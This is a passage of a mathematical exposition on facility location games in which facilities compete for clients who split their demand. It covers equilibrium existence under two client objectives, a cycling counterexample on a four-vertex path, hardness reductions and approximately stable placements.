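$$\ell'_s + \sigma'_{is} \le \ell'_r + \sigma'_{ir},$$

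where $\sigma'_{ij}$ is the weight that client $i$ places on facility $j$ after the move. If she has 3 units at $r$ and 1 at $s$, then $s$ can be busier than $r$ by up to 2. Step 4 would still show that $s$ has lost load, but its new load could be above $m$, so it wouldn't have to be in $Q$ and there would be no contradiction.

The lemma can fail under the total objective. In the earlier example with a client of weight 7, shop A had a load of 5.25 and shop B had 4.75. Before A opened, B would have had a load of 8, with 7 units from that client and 1 from its own client. A facility that moves to A from a location where its load was below 5.25 gains, but it reduces B's load to 4.75, which is less than the facility's new load of 5.25.

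Under the maximum objective, the proof doesn't require waiting times to equal loads. Suppose facilities work at different speeds, and each one's waiting time rises continuously with its load. A facility then gains load exactly when its waiting time rises. The same five steps show that the waiting time at any facility that loses load is still at least as long as the mover's new waiting time.

### Sorting the loads from smallest to largest

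The lemma leads to a lexicographic potential, which is the list of the facilities' loads from smallest to largest. Of two such lists, the one with the larger load at the first entry where they differ ranks higher. Every improving move by a facility raises the list in this ranking.

In the example, the list changes from (4, 10.5, 10.5) to (6, 6, 9). The second list ranks higher because its first entry is larger, even though its other two entries are smaller.

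Suppose the mover's load rises from $x$ to $y$. By the lemma, any facility that loses load still has at least $y$ afterwards. So another facility that had less than $y$ before the move can't have lost load, and one that had $y$ or more still has at least $y$. For any level below $y$, the number of facilities at or below that level therefore hasn't grown. At level $x$ the number has fallen, because the mover has left and no other facility has dropped to that level. So the first entry that changes is always larger than before.

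Simpler measures don't work. The combined load falls from 25 to 21 in the example, but it rises when a facility leaves a crowded vertex for one whose clients had no facility within reach. The sum of squared loads, which the clients' equilibrium minimises for a fixed placement, can also rise or fall when a facility moves. Sorting the loads from largest to smallest worked for the clients, who want low loads, but it fails here because the largest load can fall, as it does from 10.5 to 9 in the example. Sorting from smallest to largest works because any facility that loses load still has at least the mover's new load, so these losses can't cancel the rise among the smaller loads.

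*Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (2009) makes a similar argument for bottleneck congestion games, using a sorted list of the players' costs.

Krogmann and colleagues show that the list of loads, which rises with every move, cannot keep rising forever by ever smaller amounts. They use a fact that their algorithm for the loads also relies on, that when the weights are whole numbers, every load is a fraction with a denominator of at most $k$, the number of facilities. No load exceeds the clients' combined weight, so there are finitely many possible loads and finitely many lists of them. A rising list never repeats, so the moves must eventually stop.

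The same conclusion holds even if the weights are not whole numbers. Each of the $k$ facilities can choose any of $n$ vertices, so there are $n^k$ placements, and each placement determines one list of loads. Since the list rises with every improving move, the facilities can never return to an earlier placement, so the improving moves must eventually end.

This also gives a direct proof that an equilibrium exists. Some placement has the highest-ranking list, and no facility has an improving move from that placement, because such a move would produce a list that ranks higher.

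### Two facilities on a path of four vertices

In 2022, Krogmann and colleagues introduced a small network that makes it possible to check every placement by hand. Its vertices form a directed path

$$v_1 \to v_2 \to v_3 \to v_4,$$

and the clients there have weights 3, 2, 7 and 1. Each client can use a facility at her own vertex or at the next one along the path. A facility at $v_1$ can therefore attract only the first client. One at $v_2$ can attract the first two, with a combined weight of 5. One at $v_3$ can attract the second and third, with a combined weight of 9, and one at $v_4$ can attract the third and fourth, with a combined weight of 8.

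There are two facilities. Under the maximum objective, the loads at four of the placements are as follows.

- At $(v_2, v_4)$, no client can reach both facilities. The loads are 3 + 2 = 5 and 7 + 1 = 8.
- At $(v_3, v_4)$, the client of weight 7 can reach both facilities. She sends 3 units to $v_3$, where the client of weight 2 also shops, and 4 units to $v_4$, where the client of weight 1 shops. Both loads are 5. The client of weight 3 has no facility within reach.
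- At $(v_2, v_3)$, the client of weight 2 can reach both facilities but uses only $v_2$. The loads are 5 and 7, and the client of weight 1 has no facility within reach.
- At $(v_3, v_3)$, the two facilities share 9 units, so each has a load of 4.5.

The next table gives a facility's load for each vertex it could choose, depending on where the other facility is.

| Other facility at | Load at $v_1$ | Load at $v_2$ | Load at $v_3$ | Load at $v_4$ |
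|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9 | 8 |
| $v_2$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | 8 |
| $v_3$ | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| $v_4$ | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

At $(v_2, v_4)$, the facility at $v_2$ has a load of 5. Its load would be 3 at $v_1$, 5 at $v_3$ and 4 at $v_4$, so it can't gain by moving. The facility at $v_4$ has a load of 8. Its load would be 2.5 at $v_1$ or $v_2$ and 7 at $v_3$, so it can't gain by moving either, and the placement is an equilibrium.

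At $(v_3, v_4)$, both facilities have a load of 5. The facility at $v_3$ would have a load of 3 if it moved to $v_1$, 5 at $v_2$ and 4 at $v_4$. The facility at $v_4$ would have a load of 3 if it moved to $v_1$, 5 at $v_2$ and 4.5 at $v_3$. Neither can increase its load by moving, so this is also an equilibrium.

There are no other equilibria, apart from those that swap the two facilities. A facility at $v_1$ can always gain by moving, because every row of the table has an entry larger than the one for $v_1$. Two facilities at $v_2$ have a load of 2.5 each, and either could get 8 at $v_4$. Two at $v_3$ have 4.5 each, and either could get 5 at $v_2$ or $v_4$. Two at $v_4$ have 4 each, and either could get 5 at $v_2$ or $v_3$. At $(v_2, v_3)$, the facility at $v_3$ can raise its load from 7 to 8 by moving to $v_4$.

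The longest sequence of improving moves in this instance has six moves. It starts with both facilities at $v_1$.

| Move | Mover's load | Placement after the move | Loads, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $(v_1, v_1)$ | 1.5, 1.5 |
| $v_1$ to $v_2$ | 1.5 → 2.5 | $(v_1, v_2)$ | 2.5, 2.5 |
| $v_2$ to $v_4$ | 2.5 → 8 | $(v_1, v_4)$ | 3, 8 |
| $v_4$ to $v_3$ | 8 → 9 | $(v_1, v_3)$ | 3, 9 |
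| $v_1$ to $v_3$ | 3 → 4.5 | $(v_3, v_3)$ | 4.5, 4.5 |
| $v_3$ to $v_2$ | 4.5 → 5 | $(v_2, v_3)$ | 5, 7 |
| $v_3$ to $v_4$ | 7 → 8 | $(v_2, v_4)$ | 5, 8 |

The lemma's bound holds with equality in the fourth move. The mover gains 1.5 units and cuts the other facility's load from 9 to 4.5, which is also the mover's new load. If each facility instead always moved to its best vertex, they would need at most three moves from the same start.

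The sorted list is a potential for this game, but the game has no exact potential. From $(v_2, v_3)$, the first facility can move to $v_3$, then the second to $v_4$, then the first back to $v_2$, and then the second back to $v_3$. The movers' loads change by −0.5, +0.5, 0 and −1. These changes sum to −1, but an exact potential requires them to sum to zero.

### Several equilibria and an unknown number of moves

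The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium. Of the two on the path, $(v_2, v_4)$ serves all 13 units of demand, while $(v_3, v_4)$ serves only 10. Krogmann and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game serves at least half of the most demand any placement could serve. At $(v_3, v_4)$, the facility at $v_3$ could move to $v_2$ without losing any load. This would let the client of weight 3 shop and raise the other facility's load from 5 to 8, but the facility at $v_3$ has no incentive to move because its own load wouldn't increase.

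Which equilibrium the facilities reach can depend on how a facility breaks a tie. If both are at $v_3$, the first to leave gets 5 at either $v_2$ or $v_4$. If it picks $v_4$, the result is an equilibrium. If it picks $v_2$, the other facility moves to $v_4$, and they reach the equilibrium that serves everyone. This second equilibrium has the higher-ranking list, (5, 8) compared with (5, 5), but no improving move leads from the first equilibrium to the second.

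The guarantee that play stops also depends on the rules for moving. If facilities may relocate without gaining, the one at $v_2$ can move back and forth between $v_2$ and $v_3$ forever while the other stays at $v_4$. Its own load stays at 5, while the other facility's load alternates between 8 and 5. If facilities move at the same time, they can cycle even when each expects to gain. With both at $v_3$, each has a load of 4.5 and would get 5 by moving to $v_4$ alone. If both move there, each gets 4. Each would then get 5 by returning to $v_3$ alone, so both return and the cycle can repeat.

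The theorem gives no polynomial bound on the number of moves either. The facilities can find each improving move quickly, but the sorted list only shows that they never repeat a placement, and the number of placements grows very fast. There are about 43 trillion ways to place 10 facilities on 100 vertices, even if we ignore which facility is at which vertex. The number of moves might be far smaller, but we can't rule out very long sequences with this argument.

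With whole-number weights, a facility that improves by moving gains at least $1/k^2$, because two different fractions with denominators of at most $k$ differ by at least that much. If the game had an exact potential, every improving move would raise it by at least $1/k^2$, so the number of moves would be at most the potential's range divided by $1/k^2$. This calculation doesn't work for a lexicographic potential, because one facility's gain can come with larger losses for others, which may then regain what they lost. *Two-Sided Facility Location Games* (Krogmann, August 2024) still lists as open the question of how quickly facilities reach an equilibrium if each one always moves to its best location.

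## Choosing locations when clients minimise their total waiting time

Krogmann and colleagues proved that the game can lack a subgame perfect equilibrium when clients minimise their total waiting time. In their example, two facilities on a path of four vertices never stop moving. If the same clients minimise their maximum waiting time instead, the facilities stop after at most six moves.

### Three moves that repeat

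The clients at $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ and $v_4$ have weights 3, 2, 7 and 1, and each can use a facility at her own vertex or the next one along the path. The loads at three of the placements under the total objective are as follows.

- At $(v_2, v_4)$, no client can reach both facilities, so the objective makes no difference. The loads are 5 and 8.
- At $(v_3, v_4)$, the client of weight 7 faces the same choice as she did between shops A and B, so she again sends 3.25 units to one and 3.75 to the other. The loads are 5.25 and 4.75.
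- At $(v_2, v_3)$, the client of weight 2 can reach both. If she places everything at $v_2$, her marginal cost is 5 + 2 = 7 there and 7 + 0 = 7 at $v_3$. She can't gain by moving any weight, so the loads are 5 and 7.

From each of these placements, one facility can gain by moving to the next placement in the cycle.

| Move | Mover's load | Placement after the move | Loads, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
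| Start | – | $(v_2, v_4)$ | 5, 8 |
| $v_2$ to $v_3$ | 5 → 5.25 | $(v_3, v_4)$ | 4.75, 5.25 |
| $v_4$ to $v_2$ | 4.75 → 5 | $(v_2, v_3)$ | 5, 7 |
| $v_3$ to $v_4$ | 7 → 8 | $(v_2, v_4)$ | 5, 8 |

After three moves, the facilities occupy the original two vertices again but have swapped places. Three more moves return each facility to its starting vertex.

A cycle doesn't rule out an equilibrium elsewhere, so we need the loads at the other placements too. The next table gives a facility's load at each vertex it could choose, for each position of the other facility.

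| Other facility at | Load at $v_1$ | Load at $v_2$ | Load at $v_3$ | Load at $v_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 1.5 | 3 | **9** | 8 |
| $v_2$ | 2 | 2.5 | 7 | **8** |
| $v_3$ | 3 | **5** | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| $v_4$ | 3 | 5 | **5.25** | 4 |

The bold entry in each row is the best the facility can do. In an equilibrium, each facility is at its best vertex given the other's location. The best reply to $v_2$ is $v_4$, the best reply to $v_4$ is $v_3$, and the best reply to $v_3$ is $v_2$. The best reply to $v_1$ is $v_3$, but the facility at $v_1$ would then do better by moving to $v_2$. No two vertices are best replies to each other, so the instance has no equilibrium.

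Only four entries differ from the table for the maximum objective. Two of them concern a facility at $v_1$, which is never a good choice. The other two are the loads at $(v_3, v_4)$, which change from 5 and 5 to 5.25 and 4.75. This change eliminates both of the earlier equilibria, because the facility at $v_2$ now gains by moving to $v_3$ and the facility at $v_4$ now gains by moving to $v_2$, where previously each was indifferent between moving and staying.

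The example doesn't depend on these exact weights. Every best reply in the table beats the alternatives by at least 0.25, and the loads change continuously with the weights, so small enough changes to the weights don't change the best replies.

(Krogmann and colleagues prove the result with a figure that shows moves from four of the placements. In one of them, both facilities are at $v_3$ with 4.5 each, and one leaves for $v_4$, where it gets 4.75. The figure calls this a best response, although $v_2$ would give the facility 5. The facility gains either way, so the result stands.)

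This instance has no pure equilibrium, but it does have an equilibrium if the facilities may choose at random. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game does, and the facilities' game is finite once we know how clients respond to each placement. In one such equilibrium, both facilities choose $v_3$ with probability 94/129 (about 73%), $v_4$ with about 20% and $v_2$ with about 7%. Each then expects a load of about 4.83 at any of the three vertices. But whatever placement they draw, at least one would want to move after seeing where the other had opened.

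### The direction of the links

The links in this example have to run one way. If clients could also travel back along them, a facility at $v_2$ could attract the clients of weight 3, 2 and 7, and one at $v_3$ could attract those of weight 2, 7 and 1. The placement $(v_2, v_3)$ would then be an equilibrium, with loads of about 6.83 at $v_2$ and 6.17 at $v_3$. The facility at $v_2$ could get at most 5 by moving, and the one at $v_3$ could get at most 6.

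Krogmann and colleagues note that their results also hold for undirected graphs. The weights on the path can stay the same, but the locations need their own vertices, so we add four vertices without demand and link each client's vertex to the locations she could use before. A facility could also open at a client's own vertex, but it would attract only that client, and another vertex would always give it a higher payoff. The best replies are therefore unchanged, and this undirected network has no equilibrium either.

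### How a facility can push another below itself

Under the maximum objective, a facility that loses load when another moves still has at least as much load as the mover. This fails for the move from $v_2$ to $v_3$, which raises the mover's load from 5 to 5.25 but reduces the load of the facility at $v_4$ from 8 to 4.75. The sorted list of loads therefore falls from (5, 8) to (4.75, 5.25), whereas under the maximum objective it rises with every improving move.

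To see where the difference comes from, suppose facilities A and B share one client of weight $w$, who uses both. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the demand from clients who can reach only A or only B. Under the maximum objective, both facilities have a load of

$$\frac{w + e_A + e_B}{2}.$$

One more unit of captive demand at A raises A's load by only half a unit, because the shared client moves half a unit to B. Under the total objective, the shared client responds half as strongly, and the load at A is

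$$\ell_A = \frac{w}{2} + \frac34\, e_A + \frac14\, e_B .$$

A facility now keeps three quarters of the benefit from its own captive demand. At $(v_3, v_4)$, the shared client has weight 7, and the captive demand is 2 at $v_3$ and 1 at $v_4$. The facility at $v_3$ therefore gets 3.5 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 5.25, and the one at $v_4$ gets 3.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 4.75.

A weaker version of the lemma still holds. Krogmann and colleagues prove that if a facility closes, no other facility loses load. Suppose some did. The same clients can reach those facilities as before, so one of these clients must have moved weight from a facility $l$ that lost load to a remaining facility $g$ that didn't. Her marginal cost has fallen at $l$, because both the load and her own weight there are lower, and it has risen at $g$. She used $l$ before the closure, so her marginal cost there was no higher than at $g$. It is now strictly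 lower at $l$ than at $g$, but she still uses $g$, which contradicts equilibrium.

A relocation is a closure followed by an opening. The closure cannot lower the other facilities' loads, and by the same result the opening cannot raise them. However, the proof compares a client's marginal costs at the same two facilities before and after the change, and a client who sends weight to a newly opened facility had no marginal cost there before. The proof therefore does not limit how much the opening can lower another facility's load.

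The clients remain as predictable as before, because their exact potential has a unique minimum for every placement. Harks also proved in 2026 that clients approach an equilibrium from any starting point if they keep shifting weight towards the facilities where their marginal cost is currently lowest. The result requires that delays don't curve upwards too sharply, a condition that waiting times equal to loads meet for any number of clients.

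But the clients' potential only ranks divisions of demand for the same placement. Its minimum is 76 at $(v_2, v_4)$, 39.875 at $(v_3, v_4)$ and 68 at $(v_2, v_3)$, so it falls once and rises twice as the facilities go round the cycle. No function can be a potential for the facilities, because their improving moves form a cycle.

The clients' stage could be much harder in a different model. Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, studied players who divide traffic over a network, where the delay on each link is a linear function of its traffic and the function may differ between players. They proved that finding an equilibrium, even with only two players, is as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. This difficulty doesn't arise in the facility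 game, because all clients at a facility wait equally long and the facilities act as parallel links, so the instability comes entirely from the first stage.

### Between the two objectives

The parameter $t$ measures how much a client counts the delay she causes herself, with $t = 0$ for the maximum objective and $t = 1$ for the total objective. We can calculate the loads on the path for any $t$ and check when an equilibrium exists. The calculation below is for this network and is not a published theorem.

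The best reply to a facility at $v_1$ is always $v_3$, which gives 9, and the best reply to one at $v_2$ is always $v_4$, which gives 8. So the only comparisons that matter are the two that determine the best replies to $v_4$ and $v_3$.

If the other facility is at $v_4$, a facility gets 5 at $v_2$ and

$$5 + \frac{t}{2(1+t)}$$

at $v_3$. The best reply is therefore $v_3$ for every $t > 0$, and the two vertices are tied at $t = 0$.

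If the other facility is at $v_3$, a facility gets

$$5 - \frac{t}{2(1+t)}$$

at $v_4$. Its load at $v_2$ depends on the client of weight 2, who can also reach $v_3$. She places everything at $v_2$ as long as $5 + 2t \le 7$, so the load there is 5 for $t$ up to 1. For larger $t$, she sends some of her weight to the busier facility at $v_3$ to keep her own placements more equal. The load at $v_2$ is then

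$$6 - \frac{2t}{1+t},$$

which falls faster than the load at $v_4$. The two are equal at $t = 2$.

For $0 < t < 2$, the best replies are therefore the same as at $t = 1$, and there is no equilibrium. For $t \ge 2$, $v_3$ and $v_4$ are best replies to each other, so $(v_3, v_4)$ is an equilibrium.

| $t$ | Load at $v_3$ in $(v_3, v_4)$ | Load at $v_4$ in $(v_3, v_4)$ | Load at $v_2$ in $(v_2, v_3)$ | Equilibria |
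|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | $(v_2, v_4)$ and $(v_3, v_4)$ |
| 1/2 | 5.17 | 4.83 | 5 | none |
| 1 | 5.25 | 4.75 | 5 | none |
| 3/2 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 | none |
| 2 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 | $(v_3, v_4)$ |
| 3 | 5.38 | 4.63 | 4.5 | $(v_3, v_4)$ |
| very large | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4 | $(v_3, v_4)$ |

Since $t = 1/n$ amounts to splitting each client into $n$ independent parts, the facilities on this path have no equilibrium for any $n$. But the gain from moving from $v_2$ to $v_3$ is $1/(2n+2)$, which shrinks from a quarter of a unit for whole clients to about 0.005 when each client is split into a hundred parts.

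The instability begins immediately above $t = 0$ only because the original weights produce ties at $t = 0$. If the client at $v_1$ has weight 3.1 instead of 3, a facility at $v_2$ gets a load of 5.1 when the other is at $v_4$. It gains nothing by moving to $v_3$ until the load there exceeds 5.1, so $(v_2, v_4)$ stays an equilibrium up to $t = 1/4$. The range without an equilibrium then runs from $t = 1/4$ to $t = 2.625$.

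The threshold at $t = 2$ is also specific to the original weights. For any $t \ge 2$, we can remove the equilibrium again by choosing a weight $a$ for the client at $v_1$ such that

$$\frac{1+6u}{1+u} < a < 3 + \frac{u}{2}, \qquad \text{where } u = \frac{t}{1+t}.$$

The upper limit ensures that a facility at $v_2$ gains by moving to $v_3$ when the other is at $v_4$. The lower limit ensures that a facility at $v_4$ gains by moving to $v_2$ when the other is at $v_3$. Some weight always satisfies both, because the gap between the limits is positive whenever $u$ is below 1. At $t = 3$, for example, a weight of 3.25 works. The facility at $v_2$ raises its load from 5.25 to 5.375 by moving to $v_3$. The one at $v_4$ then raises its load from 4.625 to about 4.72 by moving to $v_2$. Finally, the one at $v_3$ raises its load from about 7.53 to 8 by moving to $v_4$.

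An equilibrium is therefore guaranteed on every network only at the two extremes, $t = 0$ and the limit of very large $t$. At $t = 0$, the guarantee follows from the sorted list of loads. In the limit, clients split their weight evenly, so what a facility gets from a client depends only on how many facilities that client can reach. Krogmann and colleagues point out that Rosenthal's potential then applies to the facilities.

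### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Some networks have an equilibrium under the total objective, but Krogmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given network has one is NP-hard. A polynomial-time test would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time, and whether this is true is the open question of P versus NP. Under the maximum objective, no test is needed because an equilibrium always exists.

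Krogmann and colleagues start their proof from Independent Set, the problem of deciding whether a given graph has $k$ vertices with no edge between any two of them. This problem is NP-hard even if every vertex has at most three edges. They turn any such graph into a facility game as follows.

1. Each vertex of the graph becomes a location without any demand of its own.
2. Each edge becomes a client of weight 1.75 who can reach the locations at both ends of the edge.
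3. Locations with fewer than three clients receive extra clients of weight 1.75, who can reach only that location, until every location has exactly three.
4. The game also includes $k$ separate copies of the four-vertex path, and there are $2k$ facilities in total.

A facility at one of the graph's locations gets a load of 3 × 1.75 = 5.25 if it shares none of its clients. If another facility opens at the far end of an edge, the two split that edge's client equally, and each gets 3.5 + 0.875 = 4.375. More facilities nearby can't raise this, since opening a facility never increases another's load. A facility that shares a location or opens at a client's own vertex gets even less. A facility outside the copies therefore gets either 5.25 or at most 4.375, and the locations where facilities get 5.25 form an independent set.

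Suppose first that the graph has an independent set of size $k$. Place one facility at each vertex of the set and one at $v_3$ in each copy of the path. The facilities in the copies get 9 each, which is more than they could get anywhere else. The others get 5.25 each and can't do better within the graph. If one of them moved into a copy, it would compete with the facility at $v_3$. The table of loads shows that it would get 5 at $v_2$, although Krogmann and colleagues state that it would get at most 4.75. Since 5 is still less than 5.25, it has no reason to move, and the placement is an equilibrium.

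Now suppose that the graph has no independent set of size $k$, and that the game nevertheless has an equilibrium.

- If a facility outside the copies got 4.375 or less, at most $2k - 1$ facilities would be in the $k$ copies, so some copy would have at most one. A facility that moved into that copy could get at least 5, so this can't happen in an equilibrium.
- All facilities outside the copies therefore get 5.25. Their locations form an independent set, so there are at most $k - 1$ of them, and at least $k + 1$ facilities are in the copies.
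- No copy can have three or more facilities. The clients in a copy have a combined weight of 13, so at least one of its facilities would get no more than 13/3, or about 4.33. Some other copy would have at most one facility, and moving there would pay at least 5.
- With at least $k + 1$ facilities in $k$ copies, and no more than two in any of them, some copy must have exactly two. But two facilities on the four-vertex path always have an improving move, so the placement wasn't an equilibrium.

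The game thus has an equilibrium exactly when the graph has an independent set of size $k$. (Krogmann and colleagues leave out the case of three or more facilities in a copy, which the comparison of 4.33 with 5 settles.)

For example, when $k = 2$ there are four facilities and two copies of the path. If the graph is a line of three vertices, two facilities can take the ends and get 5.25 each, and the other two can each have a copy to themselves. If the graph is a triangle, any two vertices share an edge, so only one facility can get 5.25. The other three have to fit into two copies, so two of them end up in the same copy and keep moving.

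The proof would work for a range of client weights. If the clients in the graph have weight $c$, a facility gets $3c$ when it shares none of them and at most $2.5c$ otherwise. The proof needs $3c \ge 5$ and $2.5c < 5$, so any $c$ with $5/3 \le c < 2$ would work. The value 1.75 is in this range, so the error in the deviator's load does not invalidate the proof.

The difficulty comes from the number of placements. Checking one placement means finding the client equilibrium for each vertex that each facility could move to, which takes polynomial time. If the number of facilities $k$ is fixed, at two for example, checking all $n^k$ placements also takes polynomial time. The hardness result therefore applies only when the number of facilities grows with the network.

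Krogmann and colleagues observe that a path of four vertices with two facilities is enough to rule out an equilibrium, so it may be hard to find interesting classes of networks that always have one.

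## Approximately stable placements and the cost of selfish location

On the path of four vertices, facilities never stop moving under the total objective, but some moves gain them little. The facility that moves from $v_2$ to $v_3$ raises its load by only 5%, from 5 to 5.25. If relocating cost more than that gain, the facility would stay at $v_2$.

A placement is α-approximately stable if no facility can increase its load by more than a factor of α by moving, assuming the clients reach a client equilibrium after every move. With α = 1, this is an ordinary subgame perfect equilibrium. The table gives the smallest α for the most stable placements on the path, where the clients have weights 3, 2, 7 and 1.

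| Placement | Loads | Most tempting move | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(v_2, v_4)$ | 5 and 8 | $v_2$ to $v_3$, for 5.25 | 1.05 |
| $(v_3, v_4)$ | 5.25 and 4.75 | $v_4$ to $v_2$, for 5 | 1.053 |
| $(v_3, v_3)$ | 4.5 and 4.5 | $v_3$ to $v_2$, for 5 | 1.111 |
| $(v_2, v_3)$ | 5 and 7 | $v_3$ to $v_4$, for 8 | 1.143 |
| $(v_4, v_4)$ | 4 and 4 | $v_4$ to $v_3$, for 5.25 | 1.313 |

In every other placement, some facility can raise its load by at least two thirds. The best placement is therefore 1.05-approximately stable, and no factor below 1.05 can be guaranteed for all networks. Krogmann and colleagues note that their example rules out some small constant above 1, but they don't calculate it. They add that, for such a constant, deciding whether a network has an approximately stable placement is also intractable.

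Other weights on the same path give a slightly higher bound. Suppose the clients have weights 4, 3, 10 and 1. At $(v_2, v_4)$ the loads are 7 and 11, and the first facility could get 7.5 at $v_3$. At $(v_3, v_4)$ they are 7.5 and 6.5, and the second facility could get 7 at $v_2$. Every other placement leaves some facility a gain of at least 7.6%, so the best factor is 7.5/7, or about 1.071. (Like the 1.05, this is a calculation from the definition of the game and not a published theorem.)

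A factor of $k$ is easy to guarantee for $k$ facilities. *Equilibria in Two-Stage Facility Location with Atomic Clients* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2024) studies clients who cannot divide their demand, for whom no factor below about 1.618 is guaranteed. It achieves the factor of $k$ by placing all the facilities at the vertex that the most client weight can reach. Each facility then gets $1/k$ of that weight, and could not get more than all of it by moving to another vertex. The same placement works for clients who divide their demand, but a factor of $k$ is a weak guarantee when there are many facilities. For these clients, Krogmann and colleagues proved in 2022 that a 3-approximately stable placement always exists, however many facilities there are.

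### Clients who split their demand evenly

The proof uses a simpler game as a proxy. The network, the weights and the facilities' aims stay the same, but each client divides her weight equally among all the facilities she can reach, which is the rule for very large $t$.

A client of weight $w_i$ who can reach $m_i$ facilities gives $w_i/m_i$ to each. The even-split game has the exact potential

$$\Phi = \sum_i w_i\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{m_i}\right).$$

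If a facility moves into the reach of a client who could already reach two others, it gets a third of her weight, and her part of $\Phi$ grows by $w_i/3$. If it moves out of her reach, both changes reverse. The change in $\Phi$ therefore exactly equals the mover's change in load. This is Rosenthal's argument with the clients as the resources and the facilities as the players. It works for any rule under which a facility's share of a client depends only on how many facilities she can reach. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) uses a potential in the same way to show that equilibria exist in a related family of games.

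On the path with weights 3, 2, 7 and 1, the potential is 13 at $(v_2, v_4)$, where each client can reach one facility. If the facility at $v_2$ moves to $v_3$, it loses the client of weight 3, keeps the client of weight 2 and gets half of the client of weight 7. Its load rises from 5 to 5.5, and $\Phi$ rises to 2 + 7 × 1.5 + 1 = 13.5. No placement has a higher potential, and $(v_3, v_3)$ has the same potential, so $(v_3, v_4)$ and $(v_3, v_3)$ are both equilibria of the even-split game. Under the total objective, $(v_3, v_4)$ is 1.053-approximately stable and $(v_3, v_3)$ is 1.111-approximately stable. Both factors are much lower than the factor of 3 that the theorem guarantees.

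### From the even split to the total objective

Suppose the facilities stay where they are in any equilibrium of the even-split game, but the clients minimise their total waiting time instead. Let $e_j$ be facility $j$'s load under the even split and $\ell_j$ its load when the clients minimise total waiting time.

Under the even split, the highest load in an equilibrium is at most twice the lowest. If the least busy facility moved to the vertex of the busiest one, each client of the busiest facility who had divided her weight among $m$ facilities would divide it among at most $m + 1$. The least busy facility would then get at least half of the busiest facility's original load. In an equilibrium, no facility can increase its load by moving, so the least busy facility must already have at least that much.

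This factor of 2 carries over to the total objective. Since a client equalises load plus her own weight, she places the least weight on the busiest facility in her reach and the most on the least busy. The facility with the highest load in the whole network is the busiest one for every client who can reach it, so each of them gives it at most an even share. Each client who can reach the facility with the lowest load gives it at least an even share. It follows that

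$$\max_j \ell_j \;\le\; \max_j e_j \;\le\; 2\min_j e_j \;\le\; 2\min_j \ell_j .$$

At $(v_3, v_4)$, for example, the loads are 5.5 and 4.5 under the even split and 5.25 and 4.75 under the total objective.

The last ingredient is the weaker lemma that still holds under the total objective, namely that no facility loses load when another closes. If facility $p$ closes, the combined load of the others rises by at most $\ell_p$, because only $p$'s demand needs reassigning. Since none of them loses load, none can gain more than $\ell_p$. When $p$ reopens at another vertex, the other loads do not rise, so after the whole move any other facility $x$ has a load of at most $\ell_x + \ell_p$.

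Now suppose that $p$ moves and ends up with a load of $\ell'_p$. There are two cases.

- If $p$ is now the busiest facility, every client in its range gives it at most an even share, so $\ell'_p$ is at most what $p$ would get from the same move in the even-split game. That is at most $e_p$, because the placement was an equilibrium there. And $e_p$ is at most twice the lowest even-split load, which is at most $2\ell_p$.
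- If some other facility $x$ is busier than $p$, then
$$\ell'_p \le \ell_x + \ell_p \le 2\ell_p + \ell_p = 3\ell_p .$$

So no facility can more than triple its load by moving. It could more than double its load only if it ends up less busy than some other facility, so lowering the factor from 3 to 2 requires handling only that case.

### Computing a placement

If facilities moved whenever they could gain at all, they would eventually reach an equilibrium of the even-split game, but tiny gains could make this take very long. Krogmann and colleagues therefore fix a small $\varepsilon$ and let a facility move only if moving to its best vertex multiplies its even-split load by at least $1 + \varepsilon$. When no such move is left, the placement is $(3 + 2\varepsilon)$-approximately stable under the total objective.

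To bound the number of moves, consider the placement with the highest potential, and let $W$ be the client weight that can reach a facility there. Its potential is at most $W H_k$, where $H_k = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1k$, since no client can reach more than $k$ facilities. One of the vertices it uses must be within reach of at least $W/k$ of the weight. A facility that moves to that vertex shares each client with at most $k - 1$ others, so it gets at least $W/k^2$. A facility that moves to its best vertex gets at least as much. At least a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of its new load is gain, and the potential rises by the same amount. The number of moves is therefore at most

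$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,k^2 H_k .$$

With 10 facilities and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 3,200 moves for a factor of 3.2. The size of the network affects how long each move takes to find, but not the number of moves.

Dropping $\varepsilon$ would probably rule out a fast algorithm, because Krogmann and colleagues show that finding an exact equilibrium of the even-split game is PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. In these problems, a computer can quickly find an improving change if there is one, but it may need a huge number of them to reach a solution. A PLS-complete problem is as hard as any other in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for one.

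They start from a PLS-complete problem called local max-cut. Given a graph with weighted edges, we have to divide its vertices into two groups so that moving any one vertex to the other group would not increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. In the facility game, each vertex of the graph becomes a pair of locations, left and right. Heavy clients around each pair ensure that in equilibrium exactly one facility opens there, and its choice of left or right puts the vertex in one of the two groups. For each edge we add two clients with the edge's weight. One can reach the left locations of both endpoints and the other can reach both right locations. If the two facilities choose different sides, each gets one of these clients to itself. If they choose the same side, they share one client and the other goes unserved. Each facility therefore wants to be on the opposite side from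 its neighbours, weighted by the edges, and an equilibrium is a solution to the max-cut problem. (The published construction links the left location of one endpoint to the right location of the other. This would reward facilities for choosing the same side, but linking equal sides repairs the proof.)

### How much the proxy can lose

The factor of 3 might be too pessimistic, but the proxy cannot guarantee a factor below 2. Krogmann and colleagues show this with a family of networks in which one attractive location stays empty. For a given number $g$, the network contains $g$ groups of $g$ locations each.

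1. Each of these $g^2$ locations has its own client of weight $2 - 2/g$, who can shop nowhere else.
2. Each group also has a client of weight 1 who can reach all $g$ locations in the group, as well as a central location that all the groups share.
3. Away from all of this is an isolated location with a client of weight 1.

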